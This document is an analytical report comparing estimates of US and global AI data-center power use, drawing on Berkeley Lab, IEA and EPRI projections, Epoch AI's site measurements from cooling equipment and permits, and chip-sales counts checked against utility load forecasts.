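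The other scenarios change the number of chips, but electricity use doesn't change in proportion. A shorter lifetime removes about 16% of AI servers but only 9.1% of electricity use, because ordinary computing continues as before and the servers that retire early are the oldest, which tend to draw less power.

Even if a future survey found that data centers used exactly the 649 TWh that the Reference Case projects for 2030, the number of AI servers would remain uncertain by more than a fifth. The Reference Case reaches that total with nearly 19 million AI servers, but about 15 million would use the same electricity if inference servers ran as they do in the High Inference Energy case.

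The full range of 521 to 843 TWh may also be too narrow, because the update holds operational power and PUE constant. The researchers varied both in the 2024 report but now consider the data on them reliable. The operational power data come from H100 servers in training, while most of the electricity projected for 2030 goes to inference on newer chips. On the other hand, the uncertain values are unlikely to all turn out high or all turn out low, and the researchers describe the range as a stress test.

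### The IEA and EPRI projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA) and EPRI also publish widely used estimates for the United States. The IEA is an intergovernmental body that models the rest of the world as well. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) compares the IEA's figures with those from EPRI and the 2024 Berkeley Lab report. The table uses the June 2026 update instead of the 2024 report.

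| Estimate | Starting point | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Equipment shipments | 192 TWh | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| IEA | Equipment shipments | 183 TWh | 426 TWh |
| EPRI | Construction projects | 177–192 TWh | about 380–790 TWh |

Mytton finds it encouraging that the historical figures now broadly agree, since estimates used to vary widely. But he also notes that the IEA extended the Berkeley Lab method to the whole world. Agreement between the IEA and Berkeley Lab estimates shows that the same method gives similar results with similar inputs, but it is little evidence that the inputs are right.

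Although Berkeley Lab and the IEA share a method, Berkeley Lab's projection for 2030 is 52% higher than the IEA's, which is below even the lowest Berkeley Lab scenario. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about future shipments of servers and accelerators. The IEA published its U.S. projection in early 2025, while the Berkeley Lab update uses shipment data available through November 2025.

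The IEA's updated global outlook, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 485 TWh for the world's data centers in 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030, close to its earlier projection. These figures are hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's. Smith and colleagues estimate that American use grew 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, which leaves 251 TWh for other countries. Subtracting Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh for the United States from the 2030 world total leaves 301 TWh. Data-center electricity use outside the United States would then grow by only 20% in five years, while American use nearly tripled. Either the IEA's world total is too low, the Berkeley Lab projection is too high, or both.

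EPRI's projection is the most independent of the three because it starts from construction projects instead of chips. Its low scenario assumes that most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning are operating by 2030. The high scenario includes every project in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. EPRI raised its projections by about 60% from 2024, mainly because developers had announced and started many more projects.

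The completion rates are assumptions, as they are for connection queues. EPRI (2026) describes announced capacity as an indicator of the pipeline, not a forecast of near-term peak demand.

EPRI may also be counting cryptocurrency mines, which the Berkeley Lab totals leave out. Its estimates of data center capacity by state include them, and if its electricity totals do too, the close agreement for 2024 is partly a coincidence. The 2024 report cites an EIA estimate that American mines used about 70 TWh in 2023, so removing them could reduce EPRI's figure by more than a third.

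Even without that problem, EPRI's range is too wide to settle the disagreement over shipments, because it contains both the IEA's 426 TWh and the Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh. The difference between those totals is more than half of the electricity use that the Berkeley Lab model projects for AI servers in 2030.

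## Checks from individual sites and chip sales

An analyst can't use the Berkeley Lab model to check the model's own shipment data, so other evidence is needed. Buildings are one source, because a large AI data center is hard to hide. It needs cooling equipment, and nearly always backup generators and a substation. Epoch AI uses these features to estimate the power capacity of individual sites, mostly without utility data.

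### How to measure a data center from outside

Epoch AI's researchers find most sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases. They come across others by chance. While looking for Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, they found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In Mississippi, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

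They then combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction dates, and the type and number of cooling units | Some buildings have no visible cooling |
| Air permits | Number and size of backup generators or gas turbines | Plans change after the permit |
| Company statements | Sometimes power capacity or the number of chips | Companies choose what to disclose |
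| Other filings, such as tax agreements | Owner, address and planned buildings | Often cover the finished campus only |

Data center developers need air permits for their backup diesel generators because the generators pollute. If a permit covers 50 generators of 3 MW each, the site has 150 MW of backup power. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, but some install much less, and Epoch AI finds that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. An analyst who relied on generators alone could badly underestimate the power capacity of the newest campuses.

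Cooling equipment is a better guide to what is already in place. Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling has to be able to remove about as many megawatts as the servers draw. The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on features that are visible from above: the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. They then calculate:

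IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because power supplies and lights also produce heat. The earlier conversion formulas then give facility power and the number of chips. If the researchers know how many chips a site has, they can also calculate its IT power from the chips. They trust that result more than the cooling estimate, but they seldom have the data.

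### Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene is a campus in Texas where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI has six sources for the campus's power capacity. Some are direct reports, and the developer, Crusoe, has published figures for both power and the number of GPUs. Others are estimates based on the chips or the cooling equipment, which consists of rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each.

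The six sources give between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building. After comparing them, the researchers chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, rather than the midpoint of about 165 MW. This choice reflects their judgment about which sources to trust.

The choice of source makes a moderate difference to the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI puts the whole campus at 824 MW of IT power now. This would be consistent with eight buildings of 103 MW each and a peak PUE of about 1.43. That PUE is higher than the hyperscaler default, as expected with air cooling. At 2,083 W per GB200 chip, each building would hold about 49,000 chips. Using the lowest figure among the sources would give 47,000 chips per building, and using the highest would give 64,000.

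Epoch AI estimates that the campus has about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or 1,240 per megawatt of IT power. The GB200 conversion gave 1,210 per megawatt, so the estimate is consistent with a campus full of Blackwell chips.

### Google Omaha

At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, a satellite image shows seven cooling towers beside one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the cooling model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 W of heat, so:

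144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this agreement confirms only the capacity of the towers. The IT equipment in the building appears to draw far less. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, puts IT power at 79 MW per building. Dividing 210.5 MW by a cooling overhead of 1.0 to 1.2 would give 175 to 210 MW of IT power, more than twice as much. Spare towers or towers that run below their nominal capacity could explain the gap. A correct estimate of cooling capacity can therefore still lead to a large error in the estimated number of chips.

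The Omaha entry also shows how much depends on dates. Each building adds the same 79 MW, but Epoch AI assumes that Google fills it with the chips available at the time:

| Building | In operation from | H100-equivalents added | Per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
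| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

A utility's records would show five equal steps in power, even though the last step contains ten times as much compute as the first. The final two rows also depend on Google installing chips in buildings it had not started constructing by May 2026.

The opening dates are also estimates. The researchers put Building 1's opening at six months after its roof was complete, because the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five of those months. Satellite images can't show whether the servers inside are running, and the Texas meter readings showed that getting them running can take years.

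### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity for two sites, and the model's estimates were almost exactly right for both. For other sites, the researchers compared the model's estimates with reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values.

These comparisons probably make the model look slightly more accurate than it is. The largest error was originally higher, and the researchers adjusted the model partly to fit the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. The margin given earlier is a safer guide, with estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means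 a range of 71 to 140 MW.

The worst published mistake came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. Evaporative towers can remove far more heat per fan (about 15 MW at Omaha), so the estimate was wrong even though the fan count was correct. The error was noticeable because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

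Errors matter less for a total than for a single site. If 25 sites were equally large and their errors were independent, the estimate of their combined IT power would be within about 7% of the true value 80% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, because a wrong default for peak PUE or a bias in the cooling model would push the estimates for many sites in the same direction.

### How much of the world's compute the sites cover

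As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database lists 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described only 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the world total. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites with 44% of the total.

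The five largest sites have 28% of that IT power. Most of the missing compute is probably at smaller or older sites, because the researchers mostly leave out data centers that opened before 2024 and many sites below 100 MW get no news coverage. Standard Amazon buildings are also harder to assess because their cooling is hidden.

Epoch AI calculates the coverage figure by dividing compute at the sites by the total from chip sales, so the figure is not an independent test of either dataset. If the sales total were 30% too high, the database would appear to cover a smaller share of the world's AI compute than it does.

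Analysts also disagree about what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart if they have the same chip owner or operator. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, the research firm SemiAnalysis counts Google's buildings in Omaha together with those across the state line in Council Bluffs, Iowa. It also estimates that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, exceed 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. Someone comparing a utility contract with a site estimate therefore has to check whether both cover the same buildings and whether the estimate includes ordinary cloud servers.

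### Counting chips from sales

Chip sales give a worldwide total that includes data centers nobody has found. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing products that the company reports each quarter. The researchers use Nvidia's comments to investors to divide it among chip models, and then divide by an estimated price:

Chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

Chip prices are the weakest part of this estimate, because Nvidia doesn't publish them and large customers negotiate discounts. The researchers allocate about $126 billion of revenue outside China to the Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200. That is 4.2 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 5 million at $25,000.

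Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch AI's model of chip sales. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its combined total is only about 2% too low, but it undercounts Blackwell chips, which are much faster. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the model's total is 7% too low in compute.

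Other companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price of a TPU from production costs and profit margins. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, along with analysts' estimates and evidence from large Trainium data centers. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Amazon figures.

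In January 2026, the sales data showed a world total of over 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 GW of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that this power figure covers only the chips, before the overheads of servers and data centers. Including cooling and the other equipment gives the 30 GW mentioned earlier for all chips sold by the end of 2025. Comparing the 10 GW with a utility's figures would therefore underestimate AI's power needs by a factor of two to three.

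The latest published total is about 20 million chips in July 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. Extending the sales data gives a more recent figure in H100-equivalents. Chipmakers sold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, judging by the shares in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, chipmakers would have sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to about 37 million H100-equivalents.

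Google's chips fit this pace well. They accounted for 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The site database also gives about 37 million H100-equivalents, if all 99 sites have as much compute per megawatt as the five largest and together cover 46% of the world total. This is only weak support because the 46% comes from the sales data.

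### What the sales counts share with Berkeley Lab's

Epoch AI's count doesn't use the IDC and Omdia shipment data behind the Berkeley Lab model, but all of these counts rely on revenue and average prices. If the whole industry has the wrong price for the B300, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

| | Berkeley Lab | Epoch AI's sales data |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | IDC and Omdia shipments | Nvidia's revenue divided by prices |
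| Google chips | IDC and Omdia shipments | Broadcom's revenue and production costs |
| Smaller GPUs, such as the L4 | Included | Left out |
| Meta's own chips | Included | Left out |
| Area | United States | World |
| Retired chips | Removed after five years | Not removed |
| Server utilization | Needed to calculate electricity | Not used |

One clear advantage of Epoch AI's estimates is that the researchers have compared them with Huang's disclosure. Berkeley Lab's wider coverage matters for estimating electricity use, because small GPUs in ordinary servers still draw power, but they add little compute.

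The site estimates are the most independent, at least for megawatts, because the size of a cooling tower doesn't depend on what Nvidia charges for a chip. But Epoch AI uses Amazon's data centers to help estimate the number of Trainium chips, so even the site estimates aren't fully independent.

### Three estimates for the end of 2025

To make the three methods comparable, the table gives each one's estimate of American facility power at the end of 2025. This is the power that data centers would need to run every installed accelerator at its rated power, including cooling.

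| Method | Starting figure | US facility power for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | 234 TWh for all US data centers in 2025 | 10–26 GW |
| Chip sales | 30 GW for all chips sold worldwide | 18 GW |
| Tracked US sites | 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 sites | 3.5 GW |

For the Berkeley Lab row, the main difficulty is estimating AI's share of the 234 TWh. The low end uses 15%, the bottom of EPRI's range, which gives 35 TWh. The high end assumes that AI used 25% of the 192 TWh in 2024 and accounted for all the growth in 2025, which gives 90 TWh. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives an average draw of 4.0 to 10.3 GW. With the model's mix of training and inference, AI servers average roughly 40% of their rated power, so the capacity is 10 to 26 GW. This range needs no correction for growth during the year, because in the model the year-end stock of servers runs for all 8,760 hours.

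The chip-sales row starts with Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 30 GW. Epoch AI also reports that customs records suggest 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and 72% of 30 GW is 21.6 GW. Some of those chips were not yet running. If installation takes three months, the US share of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025 must be subtracted. That share needs about 3.5 GW at the GB200 conversion and a typical peak PUE of 1.3, which leaves about 18 GW.

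Epoch AI puts the tracked sites at 2.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2025. At 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the figure for CoreWeave's mixed fleet at the end of that year, that is 2.7 GW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 3.5 GW of facility power.

The tracked sites fall short of the total implied by chip sales mostly because they cover only part of the installed capacity. If 72% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents were in the United States, the 13 sites held about 23% of the American total. They account for 19% of the power, which is consistent with their chips being newer than average. The current database covers far more, but its 20.4 GW can't directly replace the 3.5 GW because it includes sites abroad and a lot of capacity that opened in 2026.

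The chip-sales figure of 18 GW falls inside the Berkeley Lab range, but that range is wide and the two methods share some inputs. The overlap also depends on the assumption that AI servers average 40% of their rated power. At 60%, the Berkeley Lab range would fall to 7–17 GW, just below the sales figure. The sales figure is also uncertain. It assumes that facility power is 2.5 times chip power, but Epoch AI elsewhere describes the ratio as roughly 2, which would reduce the figure to about 14 GW.

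The American share matters less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives another estimate, about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset, and using it would add less than 1 GW.

EPRI's estimate of about 5 GW of American AI capacity in August 2025 is hard to reconcile with any of the evidence here except the tracked sites. Four months of growth can't explain the difference from 18 GW. EPRI's figure is close to the average power draw in the Berkeley Lab calculation, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing capacity with consumption. EPRI may also have missed many smaller sites.

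An analyst who wanted a single range could reasonably use 14 to 22 GW. The lower half of the Berkeley Lab range would be right only if chip sales were much lower than Nvidia's disclosure supports or the American share were much smaller.

### Could chipmakers fill the utilities' forecasts?

Chip supply can also set an upper limit on electricity forecasts, because a data center without accelerators uses little power. Berkeley Lab's 2024 projection already accounted for this, since its range depended partly on GPU availability, The Star reported. Chip supply is a more independent check on utilities' forecasts, which come mainly from developers' requests.

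The best-known attempt is London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). The consultancy wrote it for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which worries that customers will pay for infrastructure that data centers never use. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up data center forecasts from grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the American power sector. They show growth of 57 GW from 2025 to 2030.
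2. Estimate the power each chip needs, including cooling and other equipment. This rises from about 1,500 W in 2025 to 1,750 W in 2030.
3. Divide the growth by the power per chip. The United States would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. Estimate world production. It starts at 3.85 million chips in 2023 and grows by an average of 10.7% a year, to 7.9 million in 2030.

On these figures, all the chips made from 2025 to 2030 could use 63 GW. The American forecasts would require 90% of those chips. The consultancy estimated that the United States currently accounts for slightly under half of demand, and concluded that the forecasts were not credible.

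The logic is sound, but the production estimate was already far too low when the consultancy published it. The growth rates come from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, including chips for phones and cars. Production of AI chips can grow much faster than that if manufacturers devote more of their factory capacity to it.

Huang's disclosure shows how large the error is. London Economics International expected the world to make about 5.1 million chips in 2025. It kept the amount of silicon per chip constant, so a Blackwell chip, which has two pieces of silicon, should count as about two of its chips. On that basis, Nvidia had shipped the equivalent of 6 million chips in Blackwells alone by October, probably only about 600,000 of them before February. That total excludes H100s, Google TPUs and all sales to China.

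The American share also looks too low. The consultancy based it on the location of data centers of all kinds and on Nvidia's revenue by country. More than half of that revenue came from outside the United States, but server assemblers abroad may ship the finished machines to American data centers. The customs estimate of the American share, which is based on tracing the chips further along their route, is 72%.

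With newer figures, the ceiling is well above the forecasts. The chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 need about 4.9 GW of facility power. If chipmakers sold chips needing that much power every quarter for the next five years, the total would be 97 GW, and 72% of that is 70 GW. The forecasts that the consultancy tested come to 57 GW, or about 74 GW when scaled up to the whole country. Chips sold during 2025 would more than cover the difference between 70 and 74 GW.

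Others have reached milder versions of the consultancy's conclusion. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) lists limits on chip manufacturing, better efficiency and unpredictable demand for AI as three reasons why future electricity demand is uncertain. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* compares utilities' forecasts of data center load with market analysts' reports and finds that the forecasts are probably about 25 GW too high. Utilities expected 90 GW of new data center load by 2030 and the analysts about 65 GW, according to Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*.

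Duplicate requests are a likelier cause of that 25 GW than a chip shortage, because modest growth in chip sales would be enough to fill 90 GW. CIO Dive's article on the London Economics study cites Astrid Atkinson, chief executive of the grid software company Camus Energy, who said utilities see five to ten times more requests than data centers that developers will build. The article also reports that the Department of Energy expected data centers to need about 50 GW of new peak capacity by 2030, while scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric ranged from 16 to 65 GW.

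The ceiling is still useful for checking the most extreme forecasts. ERCOT's preliminary forecast for 2029 is about 192 GW above the grid's 2023 record. Suppose that three-quarters of this increase, or 144 GW, is for data centers. If compute sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency improves by the 33–52% a year that EPRI assumes, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 a year. American data centers would then receive enough chips from 2026 to 2029 to use roughly 190 to 270 GW. Texas would need between half and three-quarters of those chips to use 144 GW, even if sales grew this rapidly for all four years.
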